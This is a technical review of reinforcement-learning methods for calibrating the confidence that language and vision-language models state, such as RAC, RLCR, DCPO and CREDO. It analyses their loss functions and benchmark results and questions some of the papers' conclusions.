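The ranking loss for a pair of answers, one right and one wrong, is zero once the right answer has at least 0.05 more confidence than the wrong one. The loss is 0.05 if both answers have a confidence of 0.90, and 0.10 if the right answer has 0.90 and the wrong one 0.95. A group in which all answers are right or all are wrong contains no such pairs, so its ranking loss is zero.

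The corruption loss compares rollout $k$ for the clean image with rollout $k$ for a corrupted copy of severity $s$, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$\ell^{\text{corr}}_{k} = \max\big(0,\ c_k^{(s)} - c_k^{(0)} + m + \alpha s\big)$$

This loss is zero when confidence is at least $m + \alpha s$ lower on the corrupted copy than on the clean image, where $s$ is the severity of the corruption. The paper doesn't give the values of $m$ and $\alpha$, but if they were 0.05 and 0.1, confidence would have to be at least 0.09 lower on a copy of severity 0.4. Rollouts are paired arbitrarily, and the loss doesn't depend on whether either answer is right.

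Both losses enter the reward as penalties on individual rollouts:

$$\tilde r = y + 0.2\,r^{\text{rank}} + 0.3\,r^{\text{corr}} + \lambda_{\text{fmt}}\,r^{\text{fmt}}$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last term rewards a valid format, with a weight that falls from 1.0 to 0.3 during training. For the ranking term, Cui and colleagues accumulate the losses of all the pairs to which a rollout belongs, but they don't give the exact formula. If they simply add the losses up, the earlier group of five right and three wrong answers gets these values, leaving out the other two terms:

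| Rollout | Stated confidence | Sum of ranking losses | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five right answers | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.97 | +0.77 |
| Wrong answer | 0.95 | 0.50 | −0.10 | −1.39 |
| Wrong answer | 0.90 | 0.25 | −0.05 | −1.29 |
| Wrong answer | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | −1.19 |

The most confident error now has a slightly larger penalty than the least confident one. If the method averages the losses over pairs instead of adding them, the three advantages are almost equal.

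If all eight rollouts give a confidence of 0.90, the ranking term has no effect. All right answers then get one reward and all wrong answers get another, so after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are the same as under a correctness-only reward.

Cui and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions with images from M3CoT, Geometry3K and ScienceQA, which cover science, mathematics and commonsense. They paired each clean image with a corrupted copy, made by applying one of eight kinds of damage at random, such as noise, fog, low contrast or JPEG compression. The severity was 0.2 for half of the copies, 0.4 for 40% and 0.6 for 10%.

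### Why compare instead of setting a target?

Cui and colleagues give three reasons for comparing answers. Rollouts for the same question share its difficulty, so differences in confidence should reflect the quality of the answers. Training on outcomes provides only a label of 0 or 1 rather than a calibrated probability, and they consider that label a poor target for borderline or partly correct answers. They also expect ranking to improve accuracy, because the model has to distinguish good reasoning from bad.

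Two facts weaken the objection to 0/1 labels. RLCR uses the same labels, and its reward is still highest on average when the model states its true chance of being right. The paper that raises the objection also trains only on multiple-choice questions, so no answer in its training data is partly correct.

The share of right answers in a group of rollouts also gives a rough probability that the model will answer correctly. Five right answers out of eight would give 0.625, though with so few rollouts the standard error is about 0.17. *CALIBER* (2026), which studies language models, recommends using this share as the target for confidence stated before the model answers, and the outcome of the individual answer as the target for confidence stated afterwards.

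*Language Models Prefer What They Know* (2025) makes a better case for comparisons. It points out that models get no specific training in rating their confidence on an absolute scale. In its text-only experiments with five models, asking a model which of two questions it was more confident about gave better confidence estimates than asking it to score each one. However, these experiments compared different questions, while RAC compares answers to the same question.

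*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) notes that a perfectly calibrated model does not help in choosing between answers if it gives them all the same confidence. This is a good argument against relying on ECE alone, but not against the Brier score, which improves further if the model gives its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones.

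### What the ranking loss leaves open

The ranking loss and the corruption loss both depend only on differences in confidence, so adding the same amount to every confidence changes neither. For example, the ranking loss is zero whether a right answer has confidence 0.95 and a wrong one 0.90, or the right one has 0.15 and the wrong one 0.10. Together, the two losses can train a model to rank its answers, but not to state the right overall level of confidence.

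Suppose a model cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so its confidence is unrelated to correctness. The average difference $c_i - c_j$ is then zero. Because the loss is a convex function of this difference, its average cannot be lower than its value at the average difference:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ 0.05 - (c_i - c_j))\big] \ \ge\ \max(0,\ 0.05 - 0) = 0.05$$

Any constant confidence reaches this minimum, and varying the confidence by more than 0.05 raises the average loss. For example, if the model states 0.9 half the time and 0.8 the other half, the average loss is 0.0625. An uninformed model therefore gets the same ranking loss whether it always states its actual accuracy or always states 0.99.

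This loss does little to teach even an informed model how far apart its confidences should be. Suppose the model writes two kinds of answer to a question, one right 90% of the time and the other 10%. Calibrated confidences would be 0.80 apart, but the average loss is lowest when they are exactly 0.05 apart. Widening the gap beyond 0.05 does not reduce the loss when the likelier answer is right, and it increases the loss in the rare pairs where only the less likely answer is right.

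With three or more kinds of answer, the ranking loss can favour a wrong ranking. Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, proved that minimising this type of loss, called a hinge loss, doesn't always maximise AUROC. For example, if three equally common kinds of answer are right 70%, 55% and 50% of the time, the loss is lowest when the 70% kind has 0.05 more confidence than the other two, and those two have the same confidence even though one is right more often.

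A smoother loss avoids this. Gao and Zhou showed that minimising the logistic loss, $\ln(1+e^{-t})$, where $t$ is the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's, does maximise AUROC given unlimited data. For the answers that are right 90% and 10% of the time, the logistic loss is lowest when

$$t = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} - \ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} = 4.39$$

This gap is the difference between the two log-odds, so it reflects how much more likely one answer is to be right than the other. It still doesn't determine the overall level of confidence.

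*Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) introduced an earlier ranking loss for image classifiers that also varied the required gap in confidence. It compared different training images and set the gap to the difference in how often the network had classified each one correctly during training. The network therefore had to be much more confident about an image it had classified correctly 90% of the time than about one it had classified correctly 30% of the time.

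RAC's ranking loss never compares answers to different questions. If a model is right seven times in eight on one question and once in eight on another, it can state 0.95 for right answers and 0.90 for wrong ones on both and incur no ranking loss. A system that decides which answers to pass to a person has to compare confidence across questions, and for that purpose this model would be overconfident on the harder one.

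One remedy is to set the confidence level in a separate step. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that if confidences are in the right order, some increasing function turns them into calibrated probabilities. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012) finds such a function by isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function to labelled examples. If answers with confidence 0.95 are right 80% of the time and answers with confidence 0.90 only 30%, the function replaces 0.95 with 0.80 and 0.90 with 0.30. But using a single function for all questions requires confidences to be in the right order across questions, and RAC does not train that ordering.

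### Results on three models

Cui and colleagues tested RAC on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with clean images and five levels of corruption. The figures below give equal weight to clean, mildly corrupted and severely corrupted images. The last column adds accuracy and ECE to give the upper limit on mean confidence.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Limit on mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
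| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Plain GRPO | 0.626 | 0.330 | 0.342 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Corruption loss | 0.620 | 0.305 | 0.319 | 0.925 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Ranking loss | 0.656 | 0.340 | 0.352 | 0.996 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Both losses | 0.634 | 0.284 | 0.300 | 0.918 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Plain GRPO | 0.514 | 0.329 | 0.349 | 0.843 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Corruption loss | 0.508 | 0.305 | 0.326 | 0.813 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Ranking loss | 0.544 | 0.340 | 0.359 | 0.884 |
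| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Both losses | 0.580 | 0.294 | 0.314 | 0.874 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | Plain GRPO | 0.438 | 0.359 | 0.386 | 0.797 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | Corruption loss | 0.520 | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.878 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | Ranking loss | 0.557 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.893 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | Both losses | 0.544 | 0.311 | 0.316 | 0.855 |

Using both losses gave the lowest ECE and Brier score for every model, and higher accuracy than plain GRPO. But the reason for the lower ECE differs between models. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the limit on mean confidence fell from 0.956 to 0.918, so the model probably became less confident. For the other two models the limit rose, and their higher accuracy is enough to explain the lower ECE.

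The models also remained very overconfident, as expected from losses that don't set the level of confidence. With both losses, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a Brier score of 0.300. It would have scored 0.232 by always stating a confidence of 0.634, equal to its accuracy. VL-Calibration reached much lower ECEs, between 0.07 and 0.10, but on other models and benchmarks.

On the two Qwen models, the corruption loss improved calibration and left accuracy largely unchanged, while the ranking loss improved accuracy but slightly raised ECE. Cui and colleagues draw this as their general conclusion, but it doesn't hold for InternVL. On that model, the corruption loss alone raised accuracy from 0.438 to 0.520 and left ECE almost unchanged, and the ranking loss alone lowered ECE. The corruption loss doesn't depend on whether answers are right, so its effect on accuracy needs some other explanation. One possibility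 is that the plain-GRPO model didn't train on corrupted images, but Cui and colleagues don't say whether it did.

For both Qwen models, accuracy is exactly 0.030 higher with the ranking loss than with plain GRPO, and ECE and the Brier score are exactly 0.010 higher, whether the images are clean, mildly corrupted or severely corrupted. Separate training runs on models of different sizes would normally vary more than this, so there may be an error in the table. Until somebody reproduces these results, they are weak evidence for what the ranking loss does.

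It is also unclear whether the ranking loss improved the ranking. The paper doesn't report AUROC, the obvious measure. With the ranking loss alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a Brier score of 0.352, slightly worse than the 0.344 it would get by always stating a confidence of 1. With both losses, it scores 0.300, which is better than the 0.313 it would get by always stating 0.918, the upper limit on its mean confidence. This is some sign of useful ranking, but the improvement could also appear if the model's true mean confidence were below that limit.

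A benchmark by Yang and colleagues would test the ranking more directly. It replaces a correct image description, line of reasoning or answer with a flawed one, keeps the rest of the response fixed and measures the change in confidence. When they replaced only the answer with a wrong one, VL-Calibration's 4B model had almost the same confidence in 78% to 89% of cases, even though the model has a low ECE.

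RAC's main table has no RLCR model or any other model trained with a scoring rule. It therefore can't show whether comparisons work better than absolute targets, which is the paper's central argument. The appendices don't fill this gap. They give the prompt, the corruption settings and the computing budget, but no scoring-rule baseline, mean confidence or AUROC. (They also list the InternVL model as InternVL2.5-8B, not InternVL-3.5-8B.)

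The paper doesn't report variation between training runs either. It mentions about 40 runs in total, including exploratory ones, but its experiments need at least 22 configurations, so they can't all have been run three times.

The paper's worked example is the picture of the train station discussed earlier. After training with RAC, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly answered that the station was old and gave a confidence of 70 instead of 90. But in its reasoning, it still inferred the station's age from the modern-looking train and described the station as "likely not very old". The lower confidence was reasonable, but the right answer didn't follow from the reasoning.

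### Does confidence now follow the image?

The corruption loss should make confidence fall as images get worse, but the results show little sign of this. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B with both losses, the upper limit on mean confidence was 0.913 on clean images and 0.918 on severely corrupted ones. With the corruption loss alone, the limits were 0.922 and 0.926. With both losses, each limit is 0.040 lower than under plain GRPO, so RAC seems to have lowered confidence by about the same amount on clean and corrupted images. For the other two models with both losses, the limit fell by no more than 0.007 from clean to severely corrupted images. Because these are upper limits, actual mean confidence could have fallen further if more answers on corrupted images were underconfident.

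Confidence may fall on all images because it starts near its maximum. The corruption loss rewards higher confidence on clean images and lower confidence on corrupted ones. A model that already states about 0.95 on clean images has little room to go higher, so training must mostly lower its confidence. If the model can't easily recognise mild damage, lowering its confidence on corrupted images will also lower it on clean ones.

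The tests also warranted only a small drop in confidence, since severe corruption lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by only 0.012 under plain GRPO. If the corruption loss requires confidence to drop by more than that, it trains the model to be underconfident on damaged images relative to clean ones. The required drop grows with the severity of the damage, not with its effect on accuracy, even though confidence shouldn't fall at all on a question the model can answer from the text alone.

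Other models also cope well with most kinds of damage. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) tested two models of about two billion parameters on 100 food photographs, each with four possible answers. Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy stayed between 0.87 and 1.00 under compression, motion blur, glare, rotation and loss of resolution. But in severe low light it fell from 0.99 to 0.22, below the 0.25 expected from guessing, while the model's mean stated confidence was still 0.87. Such low light would be a much harder test for RAC, and it isn't among the eight kinds of damage Cui and colleagues used.

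Ferdous also shows why rescaling confidence afterwards is not enough. A correction fitted to clean images lowered their ECE from 0.090 to 0.002, but raised ECE in severe low light from 0.650 to 0.756. The model stated nearly the same confidence in both conditions, so no single adjustment could correct both. A model has to recognise the damage before it can lower its confidence in response, and the corruption loss is meant to train it to do this.

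*Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) found a similar problem in three older proprietary models: GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. On 29 deliberately difficult questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened as noise, blur or compression increased. The models sometimes refused to answer when the image was very poor, which may have kept some wrong answers out of the calibration figures. RAC's multiple-choice tests don't include refusal as an option.

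A larger drop in confidence on damaged images doesn't necessarily improve calibration. The method in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* also rewards a difference in certainty between clean and noisy images, using token probabilities. Before training, changing the viewpoint or pixelating the image slightly raised the model's certainty. After training, the same changes lowered it by 1.29 and 0.86 respectively on the paper's scale. Yet ECE fell only from 65.0 to 64.2 points for the changed viewpoint and from 65.4 to 63.1 for the pixelated images, so the model was still extremely overconfident.

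### How strong should the losses be?

Cui and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on images corrupted at a single severity per run. Training at severity 0.2 or 0.4 gave lower ECE and Brier scores at every level of test corruption than training at 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0. Training at 0.2 also gave the highest accuracy. They suggest that heavy corruption removes too much of the image and makes the model systematically underconfident. The formula could contribute to the underconfidence, because it requires a larger drop in confidence as severity increases, even when accuracy barely falls.

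The results also depend on the weights given to the two losses. With the ranking loss alone, a weight of 0.2 gave the highest accuracy, 0.656, and larger weights made both accuracy and ECE worse. With the ranking weight fixed at 0.2, raising the corruption loss weight from 0 to 0.3 lowered ECE from 0.340 to 0.284 but also lowered accuracy from 0.656 to 0.634. At 0.4, accuracy dropped to 0.589 and ECE rose again.

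A drop of 0.045 in accuracy for such a small change in weight suggests that training is unstable near the chosen setting, or that results vary a lot between runs. The figures at the chosen weights match those in the main table, so the authors appear to have picked the weights using the test benchmarks. The reported gains for this model may therefore be somewhat too high.

### A ranking loss that does improve ranking

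The best evidence that comparisons can improve ranking comes from text-only mathematics. The method of Wang and colleagues, called CAPO, ranks answers by their average log-probability per token instead of a stated confidence. They show that plain GRPO, without division by the standard deviation, already makes a kind of comparison. To first order, its update increases

$$(\ell_i - \ell_j)(r_i - r_j)$$

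averaged over pairs of answers to the same question, where $\ell$ is the average log-probability and $r$ the correctness reward. This pushes the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers apart, but just as hard when the right answer is already far ahead as when it is behind. GRPO can therefore keep widening the gap in easy pairs while other pairs stay in the wrong order.

CAPO replaces this with a logistic loss. If $t$ is the right answer's average log-probability minus the wrong answer's, the pair gets a weight proportional to

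$$\frac{1}{1+e^{t/\tau}}$$

With $\tau = 0.5$, the value used for the larger model, a pair gets a weight of 0.40 if the right answer is 0.2 ahead and 0.60 if it is 0.2 behind. Pairs in the wrong order therefore have more influence on training. CAPO also ignores right answers to which the starting model assigns a very low probability, since these may be lucky guesses, and wrong answers to which it assigns a very high probability, since these may contain only a small mistake. Without this filter, entropy gradually rose and accuracy stopped improving.

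On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, AUROC within each question was 0.79 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with CAPO and 0.54 with GRPO. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, it was 0.78 with CAPO and 0.63 with GRPO. CAPO's accuracy was similar to GRPO's or better. When the 7B model's probabilities were used to choose among several answers, it solved 23 of the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 competitions with CAPO (38.3%) and 20 with GRPO (33.3%).

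Wang and colleagues don't try to set the level of confidence, because an average log-probability doesn't estimate the chance of being right. Their training and their AUROC both compare only answers to the same question. That is enough for choosing the best of several answers to one problem, but it doesn't show whether the model can tell which problems it is likely to get wrong.

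## Does calibration cost accuracy, and can it be trained separately?

Adding a calibration term to the reward usually makes a text-only model slightly less accurate. Researchers disagree about why, and several have tried to avoid this loss by training confidence separately from the answer.

### How large is the cost?

Damani and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy with RLCR, which subtracts a Brier penalty from the correctness reward. Ma and colleagues found that RLCR was 4.3 points less accurate on mathematics than their own method. Three other groups have compared RLCR with correctness-only training. The table gives each model's accuracy, in per cent, on the subject it was trained on.

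| Source | Model and subject | Correctness-only | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 63.0 | 62.1 |
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 72.9 | 72.7 |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 60.4 or 57.4 | 56.5 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 70.6 | 68.2 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, code | 58.1 | 55.3 |
| *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 64.2 | 65.3 |
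| *RL-ARC* | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 56.9 | 54.8 |
| *RL-ARC* | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.6 | 66.0 |
| *RL-ARC* | Llama-8B, mathematics | 59.5 | 52.1 |

RLCR was less accurate in eight of the nine comparisons, usually by less than three points. Llama-8B lost much more.

The 4.3-point gap is between RLCR and the method of Ma and colleagues, not between RLCR and correctness-only training. Their correctness-only model scored 60.4% with an ordinary prompt and 57.4% when it was also prompted for a confidence, as RLCR is. RLCR therefore lowered accuracy by between 0.9 and 3.9 points. The 0.9-point figure compares the models under the same prompt, but the correctness-only model had not been trained with that prompt. In that comparison, RLCR was ahead on three of the five test sets and behind on the two AIME competitions, which have only 30 problems each.

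On subjects outside the training data, the loss in accuracy sometimes becomes a gain. In *RL-ARC*, Qwen3-8B scored 51.0% on these subjects after RLCR and 47.2% after correctness-only training, but Qwen2.5-7B scored lower after RLCR, at 46.0% compared with 47.6%.

### An argument that the two aims conflict

Ma and colleagues explain the cost with a proposition about gradients. Take one question. Let $R(y)$ be 1 if response $y$ is right and 0 otherwise, and let $\phi(y)$ be the confidence that goes with it. Accuracy $J_{\text{acc}}$ is the average of $R$ over the model's responses, and mean confidence $C$ is the average of $\phi$. The calibration objective is

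$$J_{\text{cal}} = -\ell(C,\ J_{\text{acc}})$$

where the loss $\ell$ grows with $C$ whenever $C$ is above $J_{\text{acc}}$. The proposition has two main assumptions: the model is overconfident, so $C > J_{\text{acc}}$, and its right responses tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones, so $\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi) > 0$. The gradients of $J_{\text{acc}}$ and $J_{\text{cal}}$ then point against each other.

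The proof is short. With $g(y) = \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$, the gradients of accuracy and mean confidence are

$$\nabla J_{\text{acc}} = \mathbb{E}[(R-\mathbb{E}R)\,g], \qquad \nabla C = \mathbb{E}[(\phi-\mathbb{E}\phi)\,g]$$

Ma and colleagues compare directions using the Fisher matrix, $F = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top]$, which measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the model's output probabilities. Under the inverse of this matrix, the inner product of the two gradients is $\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi)$. The calibration gradient is $\nabla C$ multiplied by $-\partial\ell/\partial C$, so

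$$\langle \nabla J_{\text{acc}}, \nabla J_{\text{cal}} \rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial C}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi) < 0$$

For example, suppose a model gets a question right 40% of the time, and states a confidence of 0.95 when it is right and 0.85 when it is wrong. Its mean confidence is 0.89, which is far too high. Training can lower that mean by making the wrong responses more common, since they have the lower confidence.

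The proof treats the accuracy inside $\ell$ as a fixed number. In fact a rise in accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. With the squared loss $\ell = (C - J_{\text{acc}})^2$, counting this effect changes the inner product to

$$2(C - J_{\text{acc}})\,[\mathrm{Var}(R) - \mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi)]$$

The variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy. The covariance is $p(1-p)$ times the difference in mean confidence between right and wrong responses, and that difference cannot exceed 1. The bracket is therefore never negative, so the conflict disappears. In the example, the inner product is −0.02 when accuracy is held fixed and +0.21 when it is not. The step from the inner product to the covariance also assumes that training can change the probability of each response independently, which a real network's shared weights do not allow.

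The proposition doesn't describe RLCR either, because RLCR scores each response against its own outcome, whereas $J_{\text{cal}}$ compares two averages. When a model states a confidence of 0.9, the Brier term gives a right answer 0.8 more reward than a wrong one, on top of the reward for accuracy.

A more likely cause is that RLCR gives the model less incentive to improve on hard questions. When the model states a confidence of 0.1, a right answer gets only 0.2 more reward than a wrong one, compared with 1 under a correctness-only reward. Differences in stated confidence then have more influence on the advantage. For example, two wrong answers with confidences of 0.1 and 0.3 differ by 0.08 in reward. This could slow learning on hard questions, though nobody has isolated the effect in an experiment.

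### An argument that they agree

Liu, Wang and Xu (2025), in *C2GSPG*, reach the opposite conclusion for rewards of 0 and 1. They define confidence as the typical probability of a token in the response (the geometric mean), so calibration and accuracy training both act on the same probabilities. Their method adds a cross-entropy loss that pulls this confidence towards 1 for a right response and towards 0 for a wrong one. The training step multiplies each response's gradient by

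$$\frac{r_i - m}{1-c_i} + \beta\,\frac{r_i - c_i}{1-c_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward, $m$ the group's mean reward, $c_i$ the confidence and $\beta$ the weight of the calibration loss. Both terms are positive for a right response and negative for a wrong one. With $m = 0.625$, $c_i = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, they are 3.75 and 0.1 for a right response and −6.25 and −0.9 for a wrong one.

When rewards are graded, the two terms can have opposite signs. Suppose a partly correct response earns a reward of 0.18 in a group with a mean of 0.10, and its confidence is 0.50. The first term raises the response's probability and the second lowers it. Liu and colleagues switch off the calibration loss in such cases and rescale the rewards towards 0 and 1. On logic puzzles, these two changes raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 63.0% to 79.0% and lowered its ECE from 0.226 to 0.126.

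Accuracy fell as the calibration loss got stronger, even with rewards of 0 and 1. Raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.5 lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on mathematics from 44.6% to 43.4% and its ECE from 0.491 to 0.464. Ordinary GRPO gave an accuracy of 42.8% and an ECE of 0.501. Liu and colleagues suggest that a large $\beta$ makes the training steps too big. When Ma and colleagues ran the method on Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 57.6%, compared with 60.4% for GRPO.

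The three theoretical results are compatible because they concern different things, and none shows that calibration must reduce accuracy. Ma and colleagues consider the average confidence on a question, with accuracy on that question held fixed. Liu and colleagues consider the token probabilities of one response at a time. RLCR's theorem identifies the best policy but not how training reaches it, so a model could lose accuracy during training even if the best policy is both accurate and calibrated.

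### Separate rewards for separate tokens

Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), the method of Ma and colleagues, gives each rollout two rewards. The reasoning and answer earn the usual 1 or 0. The confidence, which the model writes afterwards, earns

$$-\lvert c - T\rvert, \qquad T = \tfrac12\,\bar y + \tfrac12\,y$$

where $y$ is the outcome of this rollout and $\bar y$ the share of right answers in its group. DCPO turns each reward into its own advantage and applies it only to its own tokens. A wrong answer with a suitably low confidence can therefore have a negative advantage for the answer and a positive one for the confidence. Under RLCR, both would share one advantage.

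The group's accuracy matters because absolute difference is a poor loss for single outcomes. If the target were just $y$, the best confidence for an answer with a 70% chance of being right would be 1, as in the earlier example of a reward based on plain distance. This is because an absolute loss is lowest at the median of its target, and the median of ones and zeros is normally 1 or 0. A squared loss is lowest at the mean, which is the true chance of being right, $p$.

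The group's accuracy is a better target for an absolute loss than a single outcome because its median is close to $p$. With eight rollouts and $p = 0.7$, the median is 0.75. Averaging eight rollouts also reduces the variance to an eighth of that of a single outcome.

DCPO's mixed target keeps part of the flaw. In a large group with 70% accuracy, the target is 0.85 after a right answer and 0.35 after a wrong one. DCPO penalizes the absolute difference between confidence and target, so if the model cannot tell whether its answer is right, its best report is the median target, 0.85, which is 0.15 too high. At 30% accuracy, its best report is 0.15 too low. Ma and colleagues prove that training confidence separately gives the right average confidence, but their proof assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, and absolute difference is not strictly proper.

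Their results for Qwen3-8B are averages over five mathematics benchmarks. All the rows use stated confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Correctness-only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO, group accuracy as the only target | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| DCPO, own outcome as the only target | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| DCPO without separate rewards | 57.3% | 0.258 |

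RLCR achieved nearly all of the fall in ECE from 0.435 to 0.128, so DCPO's main advantage over RLCR was accuracy. Giving the answer and the confidence one shared reward, instead of separate ones, lowered DCPO's accuracy by 3.5 points and doubled its ECE. RLCR also uses a shared reward but was much better calibrated than this version of DCPO, so the absolute loss probably contributed to the poor calibration.

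Two other groups have tested DCPO on Qwen3-8B. Fan and colleagues trained the model with DCPO three times on mathematics. It was more accurate than with correctness-only training (72.2% against 70.6%), but its ECE was higher (0.217, against 0.199 with correctness-only training and 0.159 with RLCR). In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, DCPO had a lower ECE than RLCR (0.122 against 0.145) and slightly lower accuracy (64.7% against 65.3%). DCPO matched or beat the accuracy of correctness-only training on mathematics in all three studies, but it wasn't always better calibrated than RLCR.

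### Reading the confidence instead of sampling it

DCPO and RLCR both have the model write its confidence as text. Fan and colleagues argue that this makes calibration harder to learn, because a written number is a random sample. If the model's written confidence has mean $\bar q$ and variance $v$, its expected squared error against a target $t$ is

$$(\bar q - t)^2 + v$$

If a model writes "0.9" with probability 0.8 and "0.3" with probability 0.2, the variance in its stated confidence adds 0.058 to its expected squared error, whatever the target is. The model can avoid this penalty by always writing the same number after a given response. It could still choose different numbers for different responses, but Fan and colleagues found that models trained with correctness-only rewards, RLCR and DCPO all used only a handful of values.

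Their method, CREDO, replaces the number with two reserved tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. If $z_H$ and $z_L$ are the network's raw scores for these tokens, the confidence is

$$c = \frac{e^{z_H}}{e^{z_H}+e^{z_L}}$$

CREDO computes the confidence $c$ directly, so it can take any value between 0 and 1. When a model writes its confidence as a number, the only training signal is the reward that the sampled number earned. CREDO can instead differentiate the squared error $(c-t)^2$ and adjust the two scores after every rollout in the direction that reduces this error.

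The target $t$ again mixes the group's accuracy with the rollout's own outcome. With a squared loss, this pulls every confidence towards the question's average. For a group of eight and equal weights, the best confidence is

$$0.5625\,\mu + 0.4375\,p$$

where $\mu$ is the chance that this response is right and $p$ the model's accuracy on the question. A response with a 90% chance of being right, on a question with 60% accuracy, gets a target of about 0.77. The mixed target has only about a third of the variance of a single outcome, but Fan and colleagues prove that larger groups do not remove the bias.

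CREDO also uses confidence to improve accuracy. It gives more weight to answers whose outcome is far from the stated confidence, such as confident errors and correct answers given with low confidence. The table shows results from one training run per method on mathematics with Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 0.717 | 0.174 | 0.820 |
| RLCR | 0.682 | 0.167 | 0.837 |
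| DCPO | 0.715 | 0.222 | 0.846 |
| Correctness-only plus a confidence head | 0.702 | 0.106 | 0.902 |
| CREDO, trained through the reward only | 0.695 | 0.262 | 0.869 |
| CREDO | 0.753 | 0.094 | 0.933 |

The confidence head is a small extra output that learns to predict whether the answer is right, while the reward for the answer depends only on correctness. Its ECE was close to CREDO's, which means much of the improvement in calibration doesn't require CREDO's other parts. The gap was wider on code, where the head's ECE was 0.125 and CREDO's was 0.052. Most of CREDO's extra accuracy seems to come from the weighting. Without the weighting, accuracy on mathematics was 0.721, about the same as after correctness-only training.

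CREDO's calibration depended on direct differentiation. When Fan and colleagues kept the two tokens but trained them only through the reward, ECE rose to 0.262.

### A separate model

A second model can estimate confidence without changing the first model's answers. Damani and colleagues trained classifiers to predict, from a question and the correctness-only model's solution, whether the solution was right. Each classifier started from Qwen2.5-7B, so this approach requires running two large models. They also trained a linear probe, a much simpler predictor that uses the final layer of the correctness-only model.

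| Source of confidence, trained on HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, cross-entropy loss | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Classifier, squared loss | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On mathematics, the classifiers ranked answers better than RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. On other subjects, RLCR did slightly better, with 0.60 against the classifiers' 0.55 and 0.57. *RL-ARC* reports the same pattern for Qwen3-8B, where an external estimator had a higher AUROC than RLCR on mathematics (0.83 against 0.76) but a lower one elsewhere (0.57 against 0.66).

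Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons why RLCR's confidence may transfer better. The model writes an analysis of its uncertainty, its confidence has to keep adapting as its accuracy changes, and it can use the same internal information to answer and to estimate its confidence. They tested only the first reason separately. Leaving out the analysis at test time raised RLCR's ECE on the other datasets from 0.21 to 0.26.

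Ma and colleagues had less success with a small classifier, which had an ECE of 0.271 and an AUROC of 0.575. They conclude that correctness-only training distorts the model's internal representation too much to be repaired later. Their evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because the classifier was given only the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, not the model's internal states. The trained model's own token probabilities also had a higher AUROC, 0.749.

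### A separate stage of training

Developers can also repair confidence after reinforcement learning has finished. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, did this with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B, a text-only model that had already been through reinforcement learning. For classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label among the permitted labels. For open questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was correct and used

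$$c = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

They trained the model on seven tasks and on judging its own answers. They compared this, on the same data, with GRPO and with DPO, which trains a model to prefer the better of two responses.

| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
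| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

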